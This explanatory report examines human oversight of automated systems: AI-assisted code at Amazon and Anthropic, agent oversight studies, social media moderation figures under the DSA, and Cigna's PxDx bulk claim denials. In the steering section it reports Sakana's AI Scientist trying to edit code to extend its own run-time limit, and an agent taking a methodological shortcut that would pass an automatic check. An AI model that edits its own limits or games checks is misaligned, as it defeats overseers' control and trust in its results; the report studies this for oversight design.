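In March 2026 Amazon's website and shopping app went down for nearly six hours, which the company blamed on a faulty software deployment. The Financial Times reported in *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, then sent staff a briefing note saying that junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* presented this as a new rule.

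Amazon denies that there is such a rule. It told Fortune (2026) that these engineers do not need senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes, and that only one of the incidents discussed at the meeting was related to AI. According to Fortune's account of a company blog post, an engineer in that case followed bad advice that an agent had taken from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code.

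At least some people at Amazon appear to have seen a wider problem. The Financial Times viewed two versions of a paper for the meeting. The first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents since the third quarter of the previous year, but someone removed the reference before the meeting. Fortune reported that CNBC had also seen the documents. A separate outage at Amazon's cloud division in December had followed changes by Kiro, the company's own coding agent, though Amazon attributes that outage to user error.

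It is therefore unclear whether the sign-off rule ever took effect. The note may have described a plan that Amazon dropped, or a rule for one part of the company.

Under a rule like this, a company's most experienced engineers would spend most of their time reviewing code. If a senior engineer has five junior colleagues who each submit ten AI-assisted changes a week, and a proper review takes 30 minutes, sign-off takes 25 hours a week. With 23% more changes, it takes 31 hours. Some senior engineers would presumably start to approve changes without reading them, as users of Claude Code did with permission prompts.

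Requiring senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes would also select the wrong changes. Where engineers use AI for nearly everything, the rule would cover nearly every change, and an engineer who wants to avoid the wait has a reason not to mention the AI's help. Requiring sign-off for changes that could take down the whole site would be easier to enforce and would give reviewers far fewer changes to read. Even then, the reviewer has to know something the author doesn't. In the incident Amazon described, senior sign-off would have helped only if the senior engineer knew that the wiki was out of date.

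### Letting software review the code

Companies can also have an automated reviewer read the code before a person does. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) describes this practice on the team that develops Claude Code, where Claude writes roughly 90% of the code. One pull request went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. At the junior engineer's pace of one round a week, that would have taken about a year.

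Fifty rounds can mean that the reviewer was thorough or that each fix introduced something new to flag, and the number of comments is just as ambiguous. InfoQ also reports that a reviewer spent most of its effort on code that predated the change. That may uncover old faults, but it delays the new work and uses tokens on something nobody asked for. A team could test its automated reviewer by planting known errors in pull requests, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands.

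Automated review can pay for itself by saving people's time alone. At $90 an hour, a 30-minute human review costs $45, and a pull request that comes back 0.5 times on average costs $67.50 to review. If an automated reviewer halves the number of returns by catching faults first, it saves $11.25 per pull request. It is worth using at any price below that, even without counting the errors that people would have missed. Fifty rounds of automated review would have to cost less than 22.5 cents each to save money, so a team with that goal should limit the number of rounds.

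Its weakness is that a reviewer built on the same model as the author may make the same mistakes. If both misunderstand what a customer wants, the reviewer will wrongly judge the code correct. A person who knows the project might notice, but the Claude Code team says nobody keeps a complete mental model of its code. Reviewing without one seems workable for faults that a test can reveal, but it is riskier for design decisions, where a reviewer has to know how a change affects parts of the program that the pull request doesn't touch.

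The supply of people with that kind of judgement may also shrink. In the 2025 survey, a security engineer at Anthropic described a solution from Claude as "really smart in the dangerous way", meaning that only someone with experience would see the problem. Some colleagues worried about losing the skills they needed to criticise code. The junior share of Anthropic's technical hires has fallen from 27% in early 2025 to 9% in 2026. Hochstein objects that senior engineers start as juniors, so an industry that stops hiring juniors will eventually run out of people who can review. Anthropic can hire experienced engineers from elsewhere for a while, but the industry as a whole has no outside supply to draw on.

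### Auditing, watching and steering

Reading pull requests is only part of how developers oversee agents. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* draws on interviews with 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where its authors also work. The developers described setting limits before the agent starts, planning the task with it, watching it run, and reviewing the result. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, groups these activities into steering beforehand, monitoring in real time and auditing afterwards. Samir Passi co-wrote both, which partly explains why they agree. Neither measured how many errors each activity catches.

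The developers found agent-written code hard to review, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. The study describes this as choosing efficient oversight over perfect oversight. Relying on tests is a sensible way to save time when the tests are good and somebody other than the agent wrote them. But because tests check outputs, they can miss cases where the agent produced the right output in the wrong way.

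Passi and Singh saw an agent reach an acceptable answer by the wrong method in a computational biology laboratory. Researchers asked it to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The agent used one fly to represent the whole group, when it should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted tolerance and would have passed an automatic check. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". Running the same program on several other groups of flies would probably have exposed the shortcut, because the coincidence was unlikely to repeat.

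The researchers found the error by examining how the agent had worked, which can take much longer than checking an answer. Passi and Singh describe a test in which five cooperating agents had to find which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and their 7,230-word log would take about 29 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. For a question like that, it is quicker to look up the birthplaces. Reading the log makes sense when the method itself matters, as in science, or when there is no independent answer to check against.

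People watching an agent live face the same excess of information, with added time pressure. Passi and Singh therefore recommend showing them a few signs that something has gone wrong instead of every step. The lead researcher had one that takes seconds to check, for a task about how flies walk. A plot of the positions of the left and right front legs should show them alternating, and if it doesn't, an earlier step in the analysis has gone wrong.

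Such signs reveal only some errors. Python counts from zero, while MATLAB, another language the researchers had to allow for, counts from one. An agent that passes data between them without correcting for this shifts every label by one video frame, but the program still runs and the legs still alternate on the plot. A specific test with a known answer would catch this error better than a person watching.

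Steering an agent reduces how much there is to check. Developers can restrict which files it may open, cap its computing time, agree on a plan, or break a large task into pieces small enough to verify. This takes effort before any work appears and requires someone who can anticipate what might go wrong. Passi and Singh argue that employers should give overseers the time, training and authority to do this. Otherwise, overseers take the blame for failures they had no real chance to prevent.

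Steering also requires limits that the agent can't change. When Sakana AI tested its AI Scientist, a system for automating research, it limited how long experiments could run. Some ran over, and the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. If the limit had been in a separate program that the system had no permission to edit, just as a trading firm's hard blocks are separate from its trading algorithms, nobody would have needed to catch the attempt in a log.

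## Social media: moderating millions of posts a day

A social media post can reach its audience within seconds of upload, so only software is fast enough to check it first. Elton (2026) reports in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* that TikTok removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, about two million a day, and that automated detection accounted for over 97% of them. Spending three minutes on each of those videos would have taken about 13,000 people working eight-hour shifts every day, not counting any time to review the videos that stayed up.

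A platform can restore a post that it removed by mistake, so a wrong decision is easier to undo here than a bad trade. The mistake still does damage, because restoring a post about an election the day after the vote does little for its author. A harmful post also reaches more people every hour it stays up. Moderation therefore has no sharp deadline, but a later response prevents less harm.

### From upload to appeal

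Moderation starts with automatic detection. Software compares a new post with digital fingerprints of images and videos that the platform has already banned, and classifiers estimate how likely the post is to break each rule. If the score is high enough, the software acts by itself. It may remove the post, stop recommending it or suspend the account.

Less certain cases go to a queue for human moderators, along with many of the posts that users report. Everything else stays up without human review. The moderators' decisions often also serve as training data for the classifiers. The platform controls the size of the queue by setting the score at which software acts without human review. A lower threshold saves staff time but removes more legitimate posts.

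Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a platform must tell affected users why it acted and let them complain. It may not leave decisions on complaints to software alone, and qualified staff must supervise them. Users who lose can go to court or to an independent body such as Appeals Centre Europe (*Transparency Report*, 2026), whose decisions don't bind the platform.

Appeals are a form of selective review in which affected users choose the cases. They find wrongful removals efficiently, because users whose posts were removed have a reason to object. They find far fewer of the harmful posts that software missed, since the users who wrote those posts won't complain.

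### What the platforms report

The DSA requires large platforms to publish moderation figures twice a year, and since the second half of 2025 they have used a common template. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) analyses the first reports to use the template from eight platforms. *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* (2026), by the Danish government's Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati, covers the same eight and adds figures on complaints. In the table, precision is how often the software was right when it decided against a post, and recall is the share of rule-breaking posts it caught.

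| EU, July to December 2025 | TikTok | Facebook | Instagram | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions on the platform's own initiative | 259 million | 172 million | 56 million | 30 million |
| Precision | 97.6% | 96% | 97% | 86% |
| Recall | 93.8% | 52% | 73% | 0.15% |
| Complaints per month | 2.5 million | 1.1 million | 1.4 million | 67,000 |
| Complaints that led to a full or partial reversal | 46% | 30% | 40% | 27% |
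| Median time to decide a complaint | 1.9 hours | 1.1 hours | 12 minutes | 4 hours |

YouTube's first three figures leave out advertisements, which it reports separately.

TikTok's software acted on 93.8% of violating content without human review in this period, according to Social Media Today. Meta reports extensive automation, but Facebook and Instagram marked none of their decisions as fully automated in the European Commission's public database of individual decisions.

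Social Media Today reports that TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2026, 64 more than in the previous half-year. Meta reports one pool of moderators for Facebook and Instagram. The pool has at least 2,961 people, the number who speak Spanish, though some also handle content from outside the EU. YouTube lists 6,024 moderators without assigning them to a language.

Assuming 120 working days in half a year, TikTok took about 590 actions per moderator per working day in late 2025. Meta took at most 640 and YouTube at most about 40. Software probably took most of these actions, so the figures are a poor guide to any moderator's workload.

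TikTok's newer figures allow a better estimate. It removed about 104 million items in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review. People reviewed the other 6.1 million or so, which is 14 per moderator per working day. At three minutes each, those would take 42 minutes. Moderators presumably spend the rest of the day reviewing posts they leave up, handling complaints and checking the software. Without the number of posts that people reviewed and left up, outsiders cannot work out TikTok's escalation rate or how rushed its moderators are.

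The headcounts are also hard to interpret. The Danish centre notes that few platforms say whether moderators work full time or a few hours a month, and that some platforms count a multilingual moderator once for each language. The number of actions is uncertain too. TikTok reported 259 million, but Trujillo and colleagues found only 169 million in the database, although the two figures should match. X recorded nearly all its decisions in the database as made without automation on the day the content appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible.

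### Why the error rates look so good

Facebook reports an accuracy of 100%, after rounding, for software that catches only 52% of violations. Both figures can be true because nearly all posts are harmless. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025*, the company removed less than 1% of Facebook and Instagram content for breaking its rules. If that is roughly the share that breaks the rules, software that never removed anything would be more than 99% accurate.

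TikTok's recall figure is also suspect because it is identical, at 93.8%, to the share of violating content on which software acted without human review. TikTok probably divided the software's actions by all actions, so a violation counts as missed by the software only if a person later found it. Recall calculated this way would rise if TikTok dismissed moderators and those who remained found fewer violations.

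The precision figure is also hard to reconcile with the complaints. If 2.4% of TikTok's 259 million actions were wrong, it made about 6.2 million mistakes in six months. Yet it fully or partly reversed about 6.9 million decisions after complaints, and many users with a good case never complain. Some of those complaints may concern decisions made by people, or actions outside the 259 million, and TikTok may be generous in restoring borderline posts. Even so, the true error rate is probably higher than 2.4%.

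Reversal rates don't measure error rates, because users complain mostly when they think they are right. A low reversal rate can result from good moderation or from a poor appeals process. X, for example, reverses only 6% of its decisions on complaint, but three quarters of the complaints it receives never get a decision.

### Who decides the appeals?

If a person spent three minutes on each complaint, Instagram's 1.4 million a month would take about 71,000 hours, or full-time work for about 500 people. TikTok would need about 900 people, nearly a quarter of its EU moderators. The platforms don't disclose how much of this work they automate. Instagram's median time of 12 minutes suggests that software does much of it, and that staff supervise the system more than they review individual cases.

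The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions this way in two years. Each reversal is evidence that the appeals process works, but also that the platform's original decision was wrong or at least doubtful.

Independent review reaches far fewer cases. *Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren* (Glismann, 2026) reports that Appeals Centre Europe found the platforms' decisions wrong in more than 1,700 cases. These include posts wrongly left up, and posts and accounts wrongly removed.

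Account suspensions are the hardest to review, because the reviewer needs to see what the user posted. According to *EU moderation watchdog says social media giants hate taking down hate speech*, the centre received more than 14,000 disputes about suspensions but got enough material to fully review fewer than 150. Meta supplied the disputed content in fewer than 100 of over 4,600 eligible cases. When a platform doesn't supply the material within 30 days, the user wins by default, which happened in more than 7,300 disputes. Those defaults don't show that the suspensions were wrong, but they do show that an outside reviewer with enough time can still be unable to review a case for lack of evidence.

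### Deadlines that favour software

Several laws limit how long a platform may take to remove certain content.

| Law | What starts the clock | Time limit | Applies since |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU regulation on terrorist content | Order from a national authority | 1 hour | June 2022 |
| US Take It Down Act | Valid request about an intimate image published without consent, including AI-made ones | 48 hours | May 2026 |
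| India's amended IT rules | Court or government order | 3 hours, previously 36 | February 2026 |
| India's amended IT rules | Complaint about an intimate or impersonating image | 2 hours, previously 24 | February 2026 |

The EU's one-hour limit is less demanding than it looks, because an authority has already judged the content and the platform only has to carry out the order. The platform mainly needs someone on duty at all hours, which takes about five employees. Meta can easily spare that many, but a small forum may not be able to. The regulation doesn't require platforms to use automated tools.

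The Take It Down Act leaves the judgement to the platform and protects it when it removes material in good faith, even if the request turns out to be unfounded. A missed deadline can bring a civil penalty of more than $50,000. Suppose the regulator penalised only one missed removal in 100, and a wrongful removal cost the platform $10 in lost business (both invented figures). The platform would do best to remove anything with more than about a 2% chance of being covered by the Act. At that threshold, careful human review is of little value to the platform, though it still matters to the person whose post is removed.

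Requests may also increase, since AI makes such images easy to produce. Between November 2025 and January 2026, Meta removed over 344,000 advertisements for apps that create fake nude images, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026*.

Current response times suggest that platforms would struggle to meet the shorter limits. When EU users report illegal content, the median time to act is 6 hours at TikTok, 15 at Facebook and 48 at Instagram. If Instagram handled Take It Down requests at that pace, it would miss the 48-hour deadline on about half of them. It presumably prioritises them, as the DSA requires platforms to do with reports from expert organisations known as "trusted flaggers". Meta's median for trusted flaggers' reports is 11 to 12 hours, still far longer than India's limits.

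YouTube's median time is zero hours, and it processes 57% of these reports automatically. The other platforms that disclosed a share use almost no automation at this stage. It may be easier for YouTube to be fast because about 61% of its reports concern copyright, where software can match a video against the original.

A deadline applies to every case, so a short average wait isn't enough. In the earlier example of a single reviewer who spends three minutes on a typical case, the mean wait at 90% utilisation was 27 minutes, but about 12% of cases would wait more than an hour. At 80% utilisation, that share falls to 1.5%. A platform that uses people to meet a one-hour limit therefore has to pay them to be idle for at least a fifth of their time.

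Small languages make this worse, because moderators can't share one queue if they can't read each other's cases. TikTok has 11 Danish-speaking moderators, enough to keep about two on duty around the clock. Meta reports three who speak Estonian, two who speak Latvian and one who speaks Maltese, so it can't keep even one speaker of each language on duty at all times. At night it has to rely on software, machine translation or a moderator who doesn't know the language.

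### What people and models cost

*AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi et al., 2025) compared professional reviewers with six AI models on 1,500 videos from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram. The task was to judge brand safety, meaning whether an advertiser would want to appear beside a video. The videos were split equally among three categories: drugs, alcohol and tobacco; death, injury and military conflict; and children's content. The reviewers judged at most the first minute of each video. The models received the same minute along with the title, description and transcript, and answered yes-or-no questions without special training.

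| Reviewer | Precision | Recall | Total cost | Cost per video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 97% | $974 | 65 cents |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 84% | 98% | $56 | 3.8 cents |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 87% | 95% | $28 | 1.9 cents |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 86% | 96% | $28 | 1.9 cents |
| GPT-4o mini | 92% | 85% | $25 | 1.7 cents |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 83% | $419 | 28 cents |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 87% | 86% | $459 | 31 cents |

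On the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, people scored 0.98 and the models scored 0.86 to 0.91. The cheapest models cost less than 3% as much as people, and larger, more expensive models performed no better.

The comparison probably favours the human reviewers. They supplied the labels, and a senior colleague checked a sample of their work, so their score measures how often the colleague agreed with them. In one case every model correctly recognised a fictional serial killer whom the reviewer had missed. Employees of Zefr, which sells brand-safety services that combine human review with machine learning, wrote the study. The models are also old by now, and newer ones would probably make fewer mistakes, though their prices may differ.

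However, 55% of the videos in the sample were risky, compared with perhaps 1% of posts on a platform, so false alarms look rarer in the sample than they would be in use. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrongly flagged roughly 150 of the 677 safe videos, or 23%. At that rate, among 10,000 posts of which 100 broke the rules, it would catch 98 but also flag about 2,250 harmless ones. People would catch 97 and wrongly flag about 240. Typical safe posts are probably easier to judge than those in the sample, so both false-alarm estimates are likely too high. But a platform that let this model remove posts by itself would still delete far too many harmless ones.

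Combining the two works much better. If the model screened all 10,000 posts and people reviewed only those it flagged, the total cost would be about $1,900, compared with $6,500 for human review alone. Moderators would still catch about 95 of the 100 violations and wrongly remove only about 54 harmless posts. These estimates assume that people and the model make unrelated mistakes. A post that misleads one will sometimes mislead the other, so the real benefit would be smaller.

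Screening also fails when the model lacks context. All six models classified a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as drug content, and two did the same with a lawn-care video titled "grass dealer". Levi and colleagues found that the models generally did worse on content in languages other than English. Platforms also employ the fewest moderators for some of these languages.

### Fewer moderators at TikTok and Meta

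TikTok had 6,354 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2024 (Kroet, 2024, *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight*). Two years later it reported 3,738, a drop of 41%. Stricter rules on which language skills count may explain part of the fall. At an assumed $20 an hour and 1,700 hours a year, employing 2,616 fewer people saves about $89 million a year, or 47 cents for each of TikTok's 189 million EU users.

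The cuts extend beyond the EU. TikTok announced in August 2025 that it planned to lay off hundreds of moderators in London. In July 2026 it cut trust and safety jobs for the second year running, including in Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia (The Straits Times, *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year*, 2026). In August it said it would close its Nashville office, cutting 250 jobs and affecting moderation staff (Hutchinson, *TikTok shutters Nashville office, lays off 250 employees*, 2026). That month it also began offering redundancy terms in Dublin, where the net loss will be about 300 jobs after 320 new posts are counted, according to The Irish Times' *TikTok starts offering redundancy agreements to staff in Dublin* (2026). The latest EU headcount predates those departures.

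TikTok has presented layoffs as part of a move to AI moderation, according to TRT Haber's *TikTok yüzlerce çalışanı yapay zeka ile içerik denetimi kapsamında işten çıkarıyor*. It said it made its US cuts for efficiency and would keep users safe, according to Begeek's *TikTok réduit ses équipes de modération aux États-Unis* (2026).

In January 2025, Meta announced that it would allow more speech, and it has since used automation in a more targeted way to reduce wrongful removals. *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) reports that moderation layoffs at TikTok and Meta in Ireland and Spain affect hundreds of workers, while the companies invest in AI and move some of the work elsewhere.

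A platform can make fewer mistakes by acting on fewer posts, but more harmful posts may then stay up. A study by the Danish organisation Digitalt Ansvar, cited by the Danish centre, found that moderation on Instagram in the EU fell by 74% during 2025. Facebook took 3 actions for every 100 items that trusted flaggers reported, compared with 62 at TikTok. Trusted flaggers are experts, so they probably aren't reporting posts simply because they dislike them, as ordinary users often do.

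Lynda Ouazar, a former TikTok moderator, told Elton that moderators protect the public from what automated systems miss, including terrorism and child sexual exploitation. This is plausible, since people were still involved in about 6 million EU removals in half a year. TikTok's automation figures don't show whether she is right, because they count removals by software, not the harmful content that remained. Digitalt Ansvar found that TikTok took 12 days on average to moderate content after upload. The software could still have been very fast. If it removed 90% of violating posts at once, the other 10% would have stayed up for about four months on average.

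Regulators have objected mainly to the platforms' procedures and results. The Commission reached a preliminary finding that Meta's tools for reporting illegal content and challenging decisions break the DSA (Slaughter and May, *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*). In August 2026 the EU told Meta and TikTok to strengthen monitoring and fact-checking after a false rumour spread on social media that the border at Ceuta, a Spanish territory in North Africa, was open. The rumour apparently contributed to a deadly rush of tens of thousands of people (The Jakarta Post, *EU tells Meta, TikTok to boost monitoring, fact-checking*, 2026). It is unclear whether more moderators would have stopped it from spreading.

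None of these figures isolates the effect of the staff cuts. To measure it, a regulator could have people check random samples of the posts users see, before and after a cut, and count how many break the rules. If about 0.5% do, a sample of 19,000 posts would be enough to estimate that share to within 0.1 percentage points. At 65 cents a post, checking one sample would cost about $12,000 per language, or about $300,000 for all 24 official languages of the EU.

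## Health insurance: doctors signing denials in seconds

Many US states require a doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. When the patient has already had the treatment, there is little hurry; California, for example, gives insurers 30 days. Cigna, one of the largest US insurers, had its doctors sign some of these refusals in bulk. The news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum revealed the practice in 2023, using internal documents and interviews with former employees.

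### How PxDx worked

Cigna calls the system PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Software checks the procedure and diagnosis codes on a doctor's bill against Cigna's list of the diagnoses that justify each procedure. If the diagnosis is on the list for that procedure, Cigna pays the claim automatically. If it isn't, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor whom Cigna employs to rule on claims. Former employees said that medical directors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and one said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

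PxDx is rule-based software, not a model that has learned from data. It can match codes perfectly and still produce a wrong denial, because the doctor's office may have entered the wrong code or Cigna's list may leave out a good reason for a test. A medical director would have to read the patient's file to find either mistake, because looking at the same two codes again can't reveal it.

Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had bone pain, and a $350 blood test confirmed that he was deficient in vitamin D. Cigna refused to pay, calling the test not medically necessary. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer overturned the refusal.

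### 100 hours or 25,000

Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims through PxDx, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. The doctor who signed van Terheyden's letter denied 121,000 claims in two months, which would have taken about 40 hours at the average speed.

The table shows how much work the same 300,000 denials would have required at other speeds, assuming a full-time doctor works 2,000 hours a year.

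| Time per denial | Total hours | Full-time doctors needed for two months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds, Cigna's average | 100 | 0.3 |
| 4 minutes, Cigna's figure for requests made before treatment | 20,000 | 60 |
| 5 minutes, an assumed short review | 25,000 | 75 |
| 12 minutes, the most an Aetna doctor could average | 60,000 | 180 |

The last row comes from court testimony, reported by ProPublica, that one medical director at the insurer Aetna could rule on 10,000 cases a year. Cigna's monthly spreadsheet tracking its medical directors' output listed more than 70 of them, so five-minute reviews would have roughly doubled the number of directors Cigna needed.

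The doctors can't have reviewed many claims carefully, even if some reviews took much longer than the average. If they had spent all 100 hours on five-minute reviews and no time on the other claims, they would have reviewed 1,200 claims, or 0.4% of the total.

The 1.2-second average doesn't show how many denials were wrong. That may be enough time to reach the right answer on a chemical peel with no medical diagnosis. The average also isn't evidence of approval fatigue, because the doctors never saw the files and so couldn't have lost interest in them.

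PxDx is closer to the limits that trading firms set in advance. But nobody at a trading firm claims to have approved each order, whereas van Terheyden received a letter with a doctor's signature.

### What Cigna expected to save

Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who developed PxDx, told ProPublica that Cigna used to pay many small claims because reviewing them cost more than paying them. Former executives put the cost of processing a denial at a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the tests cost, and PxDx reduced that cost enough to make denying small claims worthwhile.

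In 2014, Cigna was paying every claim for one test of nerve function without review. Officials estimated in an internal presentation that year that adding the test to PxDx would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 per denial. Cigna added the test, although the officials also expected a "negative customer experience" and possibly higher costs for patients.

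The usual review would have wiped out the saving of $135 per denial. Five minutes of a doctor's time, at an assumed $150 an hour, would have cost only $12.50, about 9% of the saving. Most of the usual review's cost presumably comes from screening the claim, obtaining records and dealing with the doctor's office. Cigna could have afforded to have a doctor look briefly at whatever was already on file, though this would miss errors that only the full record reveals.

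Review would also have protected patients and their doctors, at the insurer's expense. If a wrong denial costs them $135 and the reviewer catches 80% of wrong denials, then by the break-even formula a $12.50 review is worthwhile once about 12% of denials are wrong. But that loss doesn't appear in the insurer's accounts unless the patient or doctor appeals.

Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial, according to another internal document. That would be 15,000 appeals from the 300,000 denials. Suppose 10% of the denials, or 30,000, were wrong. Even if every appeal contested a wrong denial and succeeded, half of the wrong denials would stand.

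### Cigna's reply

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". In a public statement, Cigna (2023) said that PxDx speeds up payment for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, such as dermabrasion, chemical peels and vitamin D tests. It also said that the review takes place after treatment, so no patient is denied care, and that most patients pay nothing extra because doctors in its network should not bill them for a denied claim.

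Cigna adds in a longer statement that software automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks and that PxDx denials make up less than 1% of all claims. Doctors can resubmit a denied claim with a corrected code, or appeal. The company also says that Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, uses a similar process. Cigna says the savings go to its clients and customers, and that its medical directors have no incentive to deny claims.

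The percentages are compatible with ProPublica's findings. If 300,000 denials were 6% of the claims that PxDx checked, it checked 5 million in two months. If they were also just under 1% of all claims, Cigna handled a little over 30 million in those two months, or about ten a year for each of the 18 million people in its plans. Both figures are believable. Even at these small percentages, the 2022 rate amounts to about 1.8 million denials a year.

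Cigna is also right that PxDx doesn't stop anyone from getting treatment. The harm is financial, and it falls on the patient or, if the patient doesn't pay, on the doctor who did the test. Resubmitting the claim helps if the code was wrong, but not if the code was right and Cigna's list was too narrow.

The claim that PxDx exists to speed up payment is harder to accept. It may speed up payment for procedures that staff used to check by hand, but Cigna was already paying for the nerve test without review, so adding PxDx could only slow or stop payments for that test. Savings go to employers that pay their own workers' claims and hire Cigna to administer the plan, but Cigna presumably keeps at least some of the savings where it provides the insurance itself.

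ProPublica reports that Medicare automatically blocks wrongly coded claims but does not use that system to reject claims on medical grounds. Cigna says that Medicare refuses claims without an accepted diagnosis code, and that its own process is more generous because a medical director reviews each mismatch and can discuss it with the treating doctor. Muney had told ProPublica that PxDx denials are "not reviewed by a doc or nurse or anything like that". But InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials* reports that Cigna's lawyers relied on other remarks of his to defend the purpose of PxDx.

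Cigna also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm", and repeated this in its formal answer to a lawsuit (Cigna, 2025). In the ordinary sense, any fixed procedure for matching codes is an algorithm. Cigna's claim that PxDx involves no artificial intelligence is more plausible, but this matters little for oversight, since a doctor who doesn't open the file can't correct the software's mistakes whether or not it uses AI.

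### When doctors do open the file

Cigna reviewed other cases individually, including requests for prior authorisation, the insurer's approval that a doctor must get before giving a treatment. In *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024), Debby Day, a medical director there for more than 16 years, described errors she found when she read the files closely. In one case, a nurse had recommended refusing an ultrasound of a patient's neck, but the injury was to the hip. Another file named a newborn's mother as the patient.

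In early 2022 Cigna listed a "handle time" of four minutes for a prior authorisation. Day understood this as the maximum, while Cigna said it was the average time its doctors took. The two news organisations worked out a formula for the doctors' productivity scores, which multiplied cases handled by the listed time and divided the result by hours worked. It reproduced the scores of 87% of the doctors. Cigna said the formula may be inaccurate but did not explain how.

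If the formula is right, a careful doctor can look idle by this measure. Someone who spends six minutes on each case allotted four can score at most 67%, even without taking a break. In 2020 Day's managers told her to reach 70% or risk dismissal. She asked how often appeals overturned the medical directors' decisions, but nobody would tell her.

Cigna called Day a disgruntled former employee and said it forbids doctors to rubber-stamp a nurse's recommendation. It denied tying pay to handle times or denials, and said it was reassessing the spreadsheet. It also said a doctor who only wanted to be fast would approve everything. But another former medical director said denying was faster, because the nurses had already written the justification.

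### Does pressing the button count as a decision?

Six people sued Cigna over PxDx in a federal court in California in 2023. Under their insurance plans, a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna argued that its doctors did decide, since they were the ones using PxDx to deny claims.

In March 2025, the US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected this in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). It found that the plan's wording does not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". It also let a claim proceed under California law, which reserves such denials for a licensed physician or other competent health professional. The judge wrote that, on the facts alleged, doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request cannot even oversee the algorithm.

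This was a ruling on whether the case could continue, so the judge had to assume that most of the allegations were true. The court did not find that Cigna broke the law or say how many seconds of review would have been enough. Three of the six plaintiffs turned out not to have had PxDx denials, and the court dismissed their claims about the system.

The judge acknowledged that the California rule prevents people from choosing a cheaper policy that leaves these decisions to software. The cost of doctors' time looks small. At the 2022 rate of denials, five-minute reviews would cost about $22.5 million a year, or $1.25 for each person in Cigna's plans. Obtaining full records would add to this.

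Only two plaintiffs remained by August 2026. In their *Joint Stipulation* with Cigna (2026), they reported that the company had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The two sides proposed to finish arguing in March 2027 over whether the case can proceed as a class action, and the court has set the trial for November 2027. A parallel case over PxDx is under way in Connecticut. A separate suit over UnitedHealth's nH Predict, a tool often described as AI, has also survived a major challenge, according to Potter's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New* (2026).

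### California asks for more than a signature

California has since made its rule more specific. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Physicians Make Decisions Act in September 2024, and it took effect in January 2025, according to West Hawaii Today's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance* (2025). The act's text, in the California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024), covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", so Cigna's label for PxDx doesn't affect whether the law covers it. The act also covers reviews after treatment.

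Under the Act, software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A qualified clinician must make that decision "by reviewing and considering" the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's clinical history where applicable, and the individual circumstances. A doctor who signs 50 denials in ten seconds doesn't meet this requirement, because it calls for effort on each decision.

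The Act sets no minimum time, however, only maximums of five business days for an ordinary request, 72 hours for an urgent one and 30 days for a review after treatment. Regulators may inspect the software, but to prove a violation they would also need to know what the clinician read. The Act doesn't require insurers to log which documents a clinician opened or for how long.

### Medicare's trial of AI-assisted approval

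In January 2026, Medicare began a trial called WISeR that requires prior authorisation for more than a dozen procedures in six states. Technology companies review the requests with the help of AI. The stakes are higher than with PxDx because the patient is still waiting for treatment.

A licensed clinician must review every denial before it becomes final. The law firm Mintz (2025) says insurers should decide within seven days, or two in urgent cases. The rules, as Mintz describes them, set a deadline for the decision but no minimum time for the review.

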